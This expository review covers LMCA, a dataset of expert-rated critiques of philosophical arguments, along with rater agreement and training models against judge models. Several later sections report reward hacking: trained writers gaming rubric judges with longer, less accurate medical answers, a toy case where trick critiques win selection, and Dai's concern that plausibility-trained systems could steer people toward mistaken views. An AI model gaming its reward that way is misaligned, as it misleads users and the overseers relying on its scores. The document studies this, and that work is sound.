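The first version of the dataset, from September 2025, has 951 critiques of 442 texts, which Cooper and colleagues call positions. They took the positions from books, blogs, magazines, online forums and students' philosophy coursework, and wrote some themselves. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers deliberately included critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, and some that those judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly.

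The dataset is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues announced a benchmark that includes a larger version, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions.

Raters don't see who wrote a critique, though they can often guess when a language model did. A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The rater gives seven scores between 0 and 1:

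| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
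| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have roughly numerical meanings. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and Z is true if either of them is. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A complete refutation of X would lower this to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5. The chance of Z then falls from 75% to 62.5%, a sixth less, which equals the centrality multiplied by the strength.

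The product of the two scores matters more than either score alone. Suppose a critic complains that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a test that isn't very important. One rater may see this as a weak attack on a central claim (that approval voting is good), and another as a strong attack on a minor claim (that it passes the test). They can still agree on how much damage the critique does. The overall score starts from this product, and the rater then adjusts it for things like insight, clarity and mistakes.

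The instructions, or rubric, are also meant to keep the rater's own opinions out of the scores. A critique gets no credit for strength by reporting that most philosophers reject the position, and little credit for merely disagreeing. A rater who thought of an objection long ago must score it as if it were new. A critique gets a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of the position. It also loses credit if its point is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position obviously already knows it. For example, answering a policy proposal with the point that policies can have downsides deserves a strength of 0.

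### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset concerns the is–ought gap, the idea that facts about how things are can never by themselves imply how they ought to be. The position claims to bridge the gap with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

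The argument is valid and its conclusion is a moral claim, but both premises look purely descriptive. One is about what somebody believes, and the other is about how accurate she is.

The first critique, that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought", is mistaken. Premise 1 contains the word, but only to describe what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Similarly, "Tom believes that whales are fish" is a claim about Tom, not whales. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They all gave it full marks for centrality, because the position would fail if premise 1 were a moral claim, but only 0 to 0.1 for strength.

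The third critique is that the "ought" comes from premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, and the argument doesn't work without it. The same three raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9, which was one of its largest errors on the dataset. It noted that premise 1 describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what is believed. It gave the critique full marks for correctness. The critique is short, confident and on a familiar theme, so it looks like a good objection.

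Raters can judge these critiques without deciding whether the is–ought gap can be bridged. But this example is especially favourable to the thesis, because the fault is almost a matter of logic. A critique of approval voting is more typical of ordinary argument. The position is that approval voting lets people vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critic imagines a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If the voter is sure that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think about strategy. Four raters gave this critique 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. They evidently agreed that it was a sound objection to one part of the case for approval voting but left much of the rest unaffected.

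### How closely the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues tested agreement more carefully on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They first rated the critiques without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, never just because others disagreed.

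To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues calculate an error:

0.5 × |difference in overall| + 0.2 × |difference in centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |difference in clarity| + 0.1 × |difference in correctness| + 0.05 × |difference in dead weight| + 0.05 × |difference in single issue|

The error is 0 if the ratings are identical and 1 if they are as far apart as possible. When the person finds a critique too unclear to understand, only clarity and overall count. On the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Claude Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 on overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its error was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The rater who gave the critique 0.05 had an error of 0.045.

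On the 52 critiques, the raters' first ratings had average errors of 0.08 to 0.13, compared with the average of everyone's final ratings. Their final ratings had errors of 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an error of 0.17. This comparison favours the people slightly, because each person's own final ratings are part of the average. A fairer one uses Cooper's first ratings as the standard for everybody, on all the critiques that she and another person had both rated:

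| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

People agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, but the gap was not huge. The researchers looked for critiques that AI judges found difficult, which may have widened it.

After the discussion, the vast majority of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. That agreement is still fairly rough, since under the rubric a critique scored 0.5 poses a significant problem for the position, while one scored 0.8 is most of the way to a high-quality refutation. But as the thesis predicts, the raters also came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

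Most of the large initial gaps arose because raters had understood a text differently or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs, and had little to do with philosophical commitments. Gaps on correctness often arose because a rater had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong. Some errors disappeared without discussion. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the group's final average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. She could consult the AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but she felt the second look had helped much more. Developers can pay raters to recheck their ratings, so this part of the problem is easier to fix than a clash of intuitions.

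Three disagreements stayed large. One was about what a text meant, and each side still found the other's reading implausible. Another was about an appeal to intuition. The third concerned a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. One critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about how far someone making the proposal would already have taken this objection into account. Such a person has presumably noticed that forced relocation restricts people's choices, but may not have thought about how much that matters.

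The August 2026 benchmark gives each model an LMCA score. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, this is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that matched the experts' average ratings exactly would score 100. But the experts' ratings contain some error, so Cooper and colleagues used the agreement figures to estimate that even a model with perfect judgment would score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models were still well below that.

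A simple model shows what such a ceiling implies. Suppose each rating is the score an argument deserves plus an independent random error of typical size e, and let s be the typical spread of the deserved scores. Two raters then have a correlation of

ρ = s² / (s² + e²)

A perfect judge has no error, so its correlation with one rater is √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two raters. A ceiling of 0.85 would correspond to a ρ of about 0.72 (0.85²). This assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters share a bias, the bias counts as part of the deserved score, and a judge without it would score lower.

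The correlation between raters, ρ, also depends on the spread of the scores, s. Cooper and colleagues say that scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 are harder to assign precisely than scores near the ends, and that raters sometimes can't give a concrete reason for a small difference in this range. A dataset with many very poor critiques and a few excellent ones has a large spread, so it can produce a high correlation even if raters agree poorly on the critiques in between.

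Other tests of expert agreement have been less encouraging. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on qualities such as novelty, importance and soundness. Their average correlation with one another was 0.57, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with them about as well, at 0.59. The experts agreed least on soundness, the quality closest to whether an argument works. In the Counterexample Game, Drucker and Mahowald likewise found that people's judgments were only moderately consistent. Those people gave yes-or-no verdicts on cases, often relying only on their sense of what a word means, whereas LMCA's raters had a whole argument to read and a long rubric. The rubric and the context may explain much of the difference, as the thesis suggests, but no experiment has tested this by giving the same critiques to raters with and without them.

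The agreement test also can't establish the thesis that arguments are easier to agree on than conclusions, because it measured agreement only on arguments. Testing the thesis would require the same six people's views on the conclusions of the 19 positions. Going by general experience of philosophy, they would probably agree less about the conclusions, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### Earlier research on argument quality

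*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), a study of belief bias, found that people spend longer scrutinising arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and therefore judge them weaker.

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, reports recent experiments comparing how much people's beliefs and an argument's quality affect their ratings of it. Participants gave their views on eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated an argument for each. The good arguments gave statistics or explained causes, while the bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to authority or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but in the first experiment their agreement with the claim affected the rating about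 three times as much as the argument's quality did (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*).

In the third experiment, some arguments were inconsistent, with some of the evidence supporting the claim and the rest opposing it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Since the evidence was the same, the conclusion must have caused the difference in ratings.

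This is the best evidence against the thesis, at least for untrained raters. If a developer recruited people online to rate arguments about the pigs, the ratings would probably reflect their views on animals more than the quality of the arguments. But the participants had no rubric and little reason to be careful. Training may help too. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which professional psychologists evaluated arguments better than students did, apparently because they could set aside what they already knew and consider the arguments on their merits. The arguments were partly related to psychology, so the skill may not extend to other fields. The order in which philosophers read trolley cases affected their verdicts despite their training, though they were judging cases rather than rating arguments.

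Computer scientists began collecting ratings of argument quality well before LMCA, mainly for programs that could debate or help people write. Cooper and colleagues list an early dataset from 2016 and several that IBM produced around 2020 for Project Debater, a system that debated with people. In the IBM datasets, crowdworkers either gave a single rating to a short argument, usually one or two sentences long, or picked the better of two. Arguments this short leave little room for a subtle mistake like the one about Aunt Dahlia. Other researchers have used juries' ratings of speeches in debating competitions, or tested persuasion by measuring how far an argument changes the minds of non-experts.

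Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, combined 33 of the older datasets into 46 tasks and tested eleven language models on them. The tasks cover five skills, and assessing quality includes choosing the better of two arguments, rating an argument as low, medium or high, and deciding whether a claim could be improved. Ajjour and colleagues concluded that this was the most challenging skill for the models. Scores were low, and using larger models or better prompts helped only a little. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, got these scores after seeing four examples of each task, where 1 is perfect:

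| Skill | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|
| Judging perspective, such as whether an argument is for or against | 0.66 |
| Finding arguments in a text | 0.60 |
| Reasoning about arguments, such as spotting fallacies | 0.56 |
| Assessing quality | 0.48 |

The fifth skill, writing arguments, used a different kind of score. The pattern was less clear for the smaller models, some of which did worse at reasoning than at quality. There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. Some of the "correct" labels came from crowdworkers, so a low score may mean that the model disagreed with their personal opinions. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by 2026, and its average error on the first version of LMCA was 0.34, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. Still, the result fits the broader worry about feedback. The models were better at telling whether an argument is for or against something, which is fairly easy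 to check, than at judging its quality, which is much harder to check.

Ajjour and colleagues also tuned eight of the models, either on rating arguments or on all the other tasks. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 at rating arguments when tuned on that task and 0.56 when tuned on the others. A model may therefore learn something about the quality of arguments from easier exercises, such as finding the premises. But some other models did worse without direct training. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 0.39 with it and 0.28 without it.

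### One main rater

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version of LMCA and all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the August 2026 benchmark. The benchmark has 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 arguments have more than one, and over half depend on a single person's judgment. Anyone who uses the ratings inherits this dependence. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used the 747 human-written LMCA critiques with complete ratings to test whether its training had changed models' ability to judge arguments. The test measured how far the models' ratings were from those of one reference rater.

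A single rater has some advantages. She applies the rubric in the same way throughout, while a crowd's ratings might vary with who happened to be working that day. But if she consistently undervalues some kind of argument, more data won't correct it, and a model trained on her ratings will learn to undervalue it too. A model could also do well for bad reasons. In the first version, the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. Recognising the researchers' style would therefore be enough for a decent score. (A later project trained a judge model on the ratings and tested it on reworded critiques to see whether it had merely learned such cues.)

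The researchers reply that the ratings aren't peculiar to Cooper. The next three most prolific raters had average errors of about 0.15 compared with her first ratings, and some of her own errors disappeared when she checked them. When two experts differed widely on a critique, they discussed it and could add a revised rating, but the dataset kept the original. Cooper and colleagues also planned to have two people rate more of the critiques.

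This is a good answer to the worry that Cooper has odd opinions, but it doesn't help if all the raters share them. Four of the six co-wrote the first paper, and the dataset has a lot on the subjects they work on, such as decision theory and AI safety. People with similar education and interests may agree because they are correct, or because they learned the same standards. Hours of discussion might make this worse, since a group can talk itself into a shared mistake. The instruction to respond only to reasons should help, and the blind first ratings are free of this influence. But the procedure couldn't reveal an assumption that all six held before they started. Cooper and colleagues say that different raters might have produced different results.

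### When the conclusion comes back in

Some arguments can't be rated without taking a view on the question they are about. In the simplest case, a position depends entirely on a contentious claim, such as that one should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique just denies that claim. The rater then has to decide how likely the denial is to be true. The rubric deals with most of these cases by giving low scores to critiques that offer no reasons.

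Intuition pumps, which are imaginary cases designed to produce a particular judgment, are harder to deal with. One position in the agreement test was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can. A critic asked the reader to compare two people, one born without legs and one whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, and neither could have done anything about it. The critic found it odd to say that the first is free to walk but lacks the means, while the second is not free to walk.

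Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and their scores did not converge after discussion. Readers who share the critic's reaction to the case will think it seriously damages the position, while those who feel that the government's victim has lost a freedom that the other person never lost will think it does very little damage. These reactions are closely related to what readers already believe about freedom, so when they rate the argument, they are partly rating its conclusion.

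For claims about what is intuitive, the rubric tells raters to score correctness by combining their own reaction with what they think other people would find intuitive. This makes the ratings less personal, but it also makes them partly an estimate of how popular an intuition is, which a developer would get from an ordinary vote.

Another position was that choosing an embryo because the child will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique relied on the principle that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. The deaf child isn't worse off, because without the choice a different child would have been born. Many people find this principle compelling at first, but philosophers know of serious problems with it. One is that it seems to imply we do nothing wrong in choosing a policy that makes life worse for future generations, as long as the policy also changes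 who is born. A rater could score the critique by how convincing it is at first or by how well it would hold up once these problems were raised. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two but did not always agree on how. As raters take more of the later debate into account, their ratings come closer to being verdicts on the whole question.

Cooper and colleagues report that clashes of intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation. To reduce the interpretation problems, they recommend including more background in the positions. For example, a text that stated the known problems with the principle about harm would make it clear whether the critique had to answer them. More background should help when context is missing, but it can't settle a clash of intuitions like the one about the two people without legs. How often intuitions clash depends on which arguments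 a developer collects. Some of the most influential arguments in philosophy, including Gettier's and the trolley cases, rely on intuitions about imaginary cases, so a developer can't simply leave them out.

### Good arguments for opposite views

Even with perfect ratings of arguments, people might not know what to believe. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, though they have known each other's best arguments for decades and many respect them. Suppose the strongest critique of each view scores 0.6 for centrality multiplied by strength. Under the rubric, someone who was certain of either view should then lower their probability for it to 40%. But if exactly one of the choices is rational, the probabilities of the two views should add up to 100%, and these add up to 80%. If both critiques had scored 0.3, the total would have been 140%.

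The ratings here are correct, but each measures only how much one critique would lower the confidence of someone who was convinced of a view and had thought of no objections to it. Reaching a conclusion also requires knowing how plausible each view was to begin with, how far the critiques overlap, and how well each side can answer them. People who agree on every rating can still disagree about these.

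Cooper and colleagues' second thesis is that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on conclusions. Their evidence is that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. This is reasonable, and arguments have sometimes eliminated a view. For example, the objection that logical positivism failed its own test helped to eliminate it. But the same evidence is consistent with arguments eliminating the weak theories and leaving several strong ones that nobody can choose between.

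For training, that limitation is partly an advantage. When raters choose between conclusions, strong training can turn a 60:40 split into a model that takes the majority's side almost every time. If raters instead score critiques of both views fairly, the model has no incentive to favour either view. It can earn a high reward by finding a real weakness in the case for taking one box or in the case for taking two. This would develop the model's ability to criticise arguments, which is one part of philosophical skill. LMCA contains only critiques, so it is less useful for teaching a model to build a theory or to weigh all the arguments at the end.

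### Testing the thesis across traditions

The advantage depends on raters being fair to views they reject. Suppose one-boxers give the best critique of one-boxing 0.5 while two-boxers give it 0.7, and the pattern reverses for critiques of two-boxing. If a developer hired mostly two-boxers, attacks on one-boxing would earn higher rewards, and the model would still learn the raters' conclusion. Finding out whether this happens would require a larger and more varied group than six people with similar backgrounds.

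For such a test, researchers would recruit philosophers from several traditions, such as Kantians, utilitarians, and specialists in Buddhist or Confucian ethics. The philosophers would first state their views on the conclusions, then rate the same critiques without seeing one another's scores. The researchers could check whether scores differed more between traditions than within them, and whether philosophers gave higher scores to critiques of views they rejected. They could also compare agreement about the critiques with agreement about the conclusions, a comparison missing from the original test.

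If philosophers from different traditions agreed with each other about as often as colleagues from the same tradition do, the thesis would have passed a much harder test, and a developer could use the ratings without imposing one school's views on everybody. The philosophers might still all be wrong about something, since they all have human minds and share many human interests. If they agreed about cases like Aunt Dahlia's beliefs but disagreed about cases like the two people without legs, the developer could train on the first kind and keep separate ratings for the second.

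Raters might also disagree about the rubric. Most analytic philosophers would find its rule that appeals to authority add nothing to an argument's strength natural, but someone could reasonably reply that agreement among nearly everyone who has studied a question is evidence about the answer. Philosophers in a tradition that gives special weight to classic texts would object more strongly. If ratings differed mainly for this reason, a model trained on them would learn one tradition's idea of a good argument, even if its raters were fair about every conclusion.

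Researchers could run part of the test without new raters by using Deans-Browne and Singmann's method. They would write pairs of critiques that use the same reasoning to attack opposite views, then check whether Cooper and the others give both critiques in a pair the same score.

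## Training a model against a judge of arguments

Experts rate arguments too slowly to train a model directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice and other subjects, used a typical setup of 300 training steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or 153,600 answers to score. At five minutes each, the fastest pace for rating a critique in LMCA, one person would need more than six years of full-time work. Developers therefore use a limited number of expert ratings to build a judge model, which can score as many new arguments as needed.

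### From ratings to rewards

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a judge model to the experts' ratings.
2. Have a second model, the writer, produce several arguments in response to the same prompt, and have the judge score each one.
3. Adjust the writer so that arguments scoring above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the writer produces four critiques of a text defending medical experiments on pigs, and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Training compares each score with the average, 0.4, so it strongly reinforces the last critique and discourages the rest. If the judge had given all four the same score, the writer would have learned nothing from them.

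Graded scores can be more useful than a pass or fail. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) consider a writer that passes one time in ten. If it makes eight attempts at a prompt, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all of them fail, and training then gets no signal from that prompt. A graded score can still separate a near miss from a poor attempt.

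Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to reword general questions so that a search would find the answers. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria for a judge model. Before using the judge in training, they checked that it ranked rewordings as the experts had. The small number of ratings is encouraging, but part of the reward came from an automatic check on whether the search had found the answer, and philosophy has no equivalent check.

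### Rubric rewards in other subjects

The judge often works from a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how developers first used rubrics to grade models and later to train them. In the usual form, each prompt has its own checklist. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. A checklist for an essay on the pigs might give two points for answering the objection about newborn babies and one for mentioning alternatives to animal testing. An essay that did only the first would earn 2/3.

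Rubric rewards can improve writing that nobody can mark as right or wrong. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories. An unchanging copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs. The researchers started with one criterion for these comparisons and added another every 100 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. With a fixed rubric, the gains levelled off within a few hundred steps.

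Fiction, like philosophy, has no answer key, and even experts agree only moderately about its quality. A reward for pleasing readers is nonetheless close to the real goal in fiction, because a story is meant to affect them, whereas a philosophical argument can please every reader and still be wrong.

Medicine also differs from philosophy because patient outcomes provide evidence about which answers are right. Doctors disagree about some cases, but there is a correct answer to whether a feverish baby needs emergency care. Researchers can hold back criteria written by practising doctors, too, and test whether training improves the model on them. But long medical advice, like a philosophical essay, can cover everything relevant and still get the main point wrong. Rubric training might therefore go wrong in similar ways in both subjects, even if success in medicine would be little evidence of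 success in philosophy.

### A judge trained on philosophers' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes the first of the three steps for philosophy and related subjects. It used LMCA, the collection of critiques that experts had rated by how much each one damages a position, and Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download.

Models tested on LMCA normally write out their reasoning before scoring a critique. They do this several times, and the researchers average the scores. Training a model to do this well would require good written reasoning for each critique, but the experts had mostly supplied only numbers. The researchers instead asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning beforehand, and read off the probability it gave to each digit. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities.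 For example, a model that gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each has a rating of 7.5.

The first test compared how well models ranked critiques with and without reasoning. It used a weighted ranking error, which rises when a model puts pairs of critiques in the wrong order. Without reasoning, the untrained Qwen model's error rose only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. The error of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

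Next they needed a target for training. If they had rewarded only the correct average, the model could have expressed a middling rating by splitting its probability between two extremes. They avoided this with a Gaussian target, a bell-shaped set of probabilities centred on the expert's score μ. In general, such a target gives digit d a probability proportional to

exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width. For example, if μ is 6 and σ is 1, the target is about 40% for 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, and 5% each for 4 and 8. The penalty is the same cross-entropy loss as in imitation learning, so a near miss costs much less than a wild one. This suits the data, because the experts' own ratings are uncertain.

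The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained for three epochs, or passes through the training set, each time. The model improved on the test critiques in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. On one split, they also tried training for longer:

| Ranking error | English | Mandarin translation |
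|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After three epochs | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After twelve epochs | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The twelve-epoch model halved its error after training on only 262 critiques. It apparently already had much of the relevant ability, and a few hundred ratings were enough to bring it out. This supports Cooper and colleagues' suspicion that models can be capable of good conceptual reasoning without being disposed to do it.

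Most of the judge's improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower. Before training, the judge gave 29% of them a score of 0.9 or more. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. For 42 human-written critiques with equally low expert scores, the share fell from 10% to zero. The difference between the 29% and 10% starting rates may partly reflect the dataset makers' selection method, which favoured model-written critiques that judges overrate.

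To test whether the judge had merely learned to distrust the smooth style of model-written text, the researchers had the critiques reworded. The ratings barely changed, and the trained judge was still better than the untrained one, which rules out the explanation that it had memorised particular phrases or features of style. The results in Mandarin were more mixed. The judge got worse on two of the five splits, though the longer training run suggests that three epochs may have been too few.

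A judge could still rely on shortcuts that work even when critiques are reworded. It might have learned that critiques on certain topics tend to be good, or that those alleging circularity tend to be bad. It may also have picked up the main rater's blind spots. For training a writer, the biggest gap in the evidence is about how well the judge can tell good critiques apart. Early in training, the writer's critiques will often be poor, and a judge that rejects them provides a useful signal. Once the writer stops producing poor critiques, the judge has to distinguish sound objections from excellent ones, and it improved more on other comparisons.

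The researchers had not yet trained a writer against the judge. They call this the natural next step and expect that keeping the writer from exploiting the judge's weaknesses will be a major challenge.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Training against a judge that is nearly always right can still go wrong, because training selects for high scores and some of the highest scores are mistakes. Suppose 99% of a writer's critiques are ordinary, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the judge scores them perfectly. The other 1% use a trick and deserve 0.1, but the judge gives them 0.95, higher than any ordinary critique. The trick might be to confidently accuse an argument of assuming its conclusion. Claude Opus 4 overrated a critique that made this charge against the Aunt Dahlia argument.

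Now suppose the writer makes n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, this gives:

| Attempts | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

Selecting the best of ten attempts mostly finds better ordinary critiques, but with a hundred attempts there is a 63% chance that at least one uses the trick, and an attempt that uses it always wins. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure rises at first and then falls. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, except that the writer learns to use the trick instead of producing it by chance.

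Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured the same pattern. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, and had a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

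They left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step so that no shortcut would work every time. This helped, but the scores in science still fell by 16 to 18 points. Using a better judge is another option, though Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost twenty times as much.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the rubric criteria that a medical model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its training judge. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that three leading models all considered unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, which suggests that the strong judge was applying the rubric fairly well. But while the leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using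 the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it.

Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics caused this because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and very little to things it should avoid.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the share of the rubric that the model satisfied rose from 26.6% to 32.1% after training, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message, including that advice about when to seek care not be buried in text.

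The researchers traced much of the damage to the way the reward added up points. Before any training, they edited the original model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more medical item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore raise its reward by leaving out that advice and naming another item. The researchers then grouped related criteria so that an answer got credit only if it met every criterion in a group and avoided a specified serious failure. The score on the doctors' criteria rose to 36.8, still below the original model's 54.1.

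A writer could exploit a checklist in the same way in an essay on the pigs, by mentioning Kant, animal cognition, alternatives to testing and the benefits to patients without answering the objection about newborn babies. LMCA's rubric is better protected against this because its overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength. But the trained judge doesn't do this multiplication. It gives one digit that imitates the expert's overall score, so a writer could still score well with arguments that only look central.

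Developers could watch for this without knowing any philosophical answers. Every so often, experts would rate fifty of the writer's latest critiques, which would take one person roughly four to twelve hours. If the experts' ratings began to fall while the judge's kept rising, developers would stop training. Researchers could also plant a known weakness in a judge, such as a preference for critiques of one-boxing, and see how quickly a writer learned to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for such experiments.

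### A trial with moral arguments

The closest experiment to philosophy so far comes from Google DeepMind. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgment. The researchers collected 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each between two duties, and used a logic program to confirm that the character could not fulfil both under their formalisation of the dilemma. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training reinforced the winners.

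At the start, the model judged arguments reasonably well. The researchers tested it on pairs of short arguments that people had already rated, showing each pair in both orders. When the model picked the same argument both times, it agreed with the human ratings in 78.5% of cases, and in 93.3% when the human preference was strongest.

Training made the model more decisive. On difficult moral choices, reversing the order of the options had changed its verdict 14.3% of the time, and this fell to 6.6%. By that measure, the model had become less prone to the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers. Its moral judgment did not improve along with its consistency:

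| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The change in writing style suggests that the model learned to sound like a firm adviser. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers tracked, and the trained model used these words much more often. It used "because" and "though" less. Careful moral argument depends on giving reasons and admitting exceptions, so the change looks like a step backwards, although sounding firm may have some value.

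The experiment used a small model to judge its own work, and an expert-trained judge might have rewarded better arguments. Choosing the moral of a fable also partly tests reading comprehension. Still, the experiment gives a direct reason to doubt that a model will think better just because its arguments win more comparisons.

### Dai's objection to training for plausibility

Regular checks by experts would catch tricks that fool the judge but not the experts. But Wei Dai objects that people, including experts, begin in a state of philosophical confusion and can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path their thinking takes. Dai's examples are the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions. An AI system trained to produce what people find plausible might therefore lead them to any of these philosophies, and their approval would not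 be evidence that it was the right one.

In the toy example with the trick critiques, the experts could see that the trick deserved 0.1. Dai worries about flawed arguments that the experts would also score 0.95. Nobody has a stronger judge to reveal those mistakes, so the two curves that Yang and colleagues saw diverge would keep rising together.

Dai also doubts that human evaluation can withstand this kind of pressure. Nobody has tested human judgment on most of the inputs that a very capable AI system could produce, and people may respond to some of them in bizarre ways. A system rewarded for good evaluations is in effect searching for whatever inputs produce them. Even without deceiving anyone, it could lead people to sincerely endorse mistaken values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can already change opinions more than champion debaters can, so the pressure on evaluators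 could be considerable.

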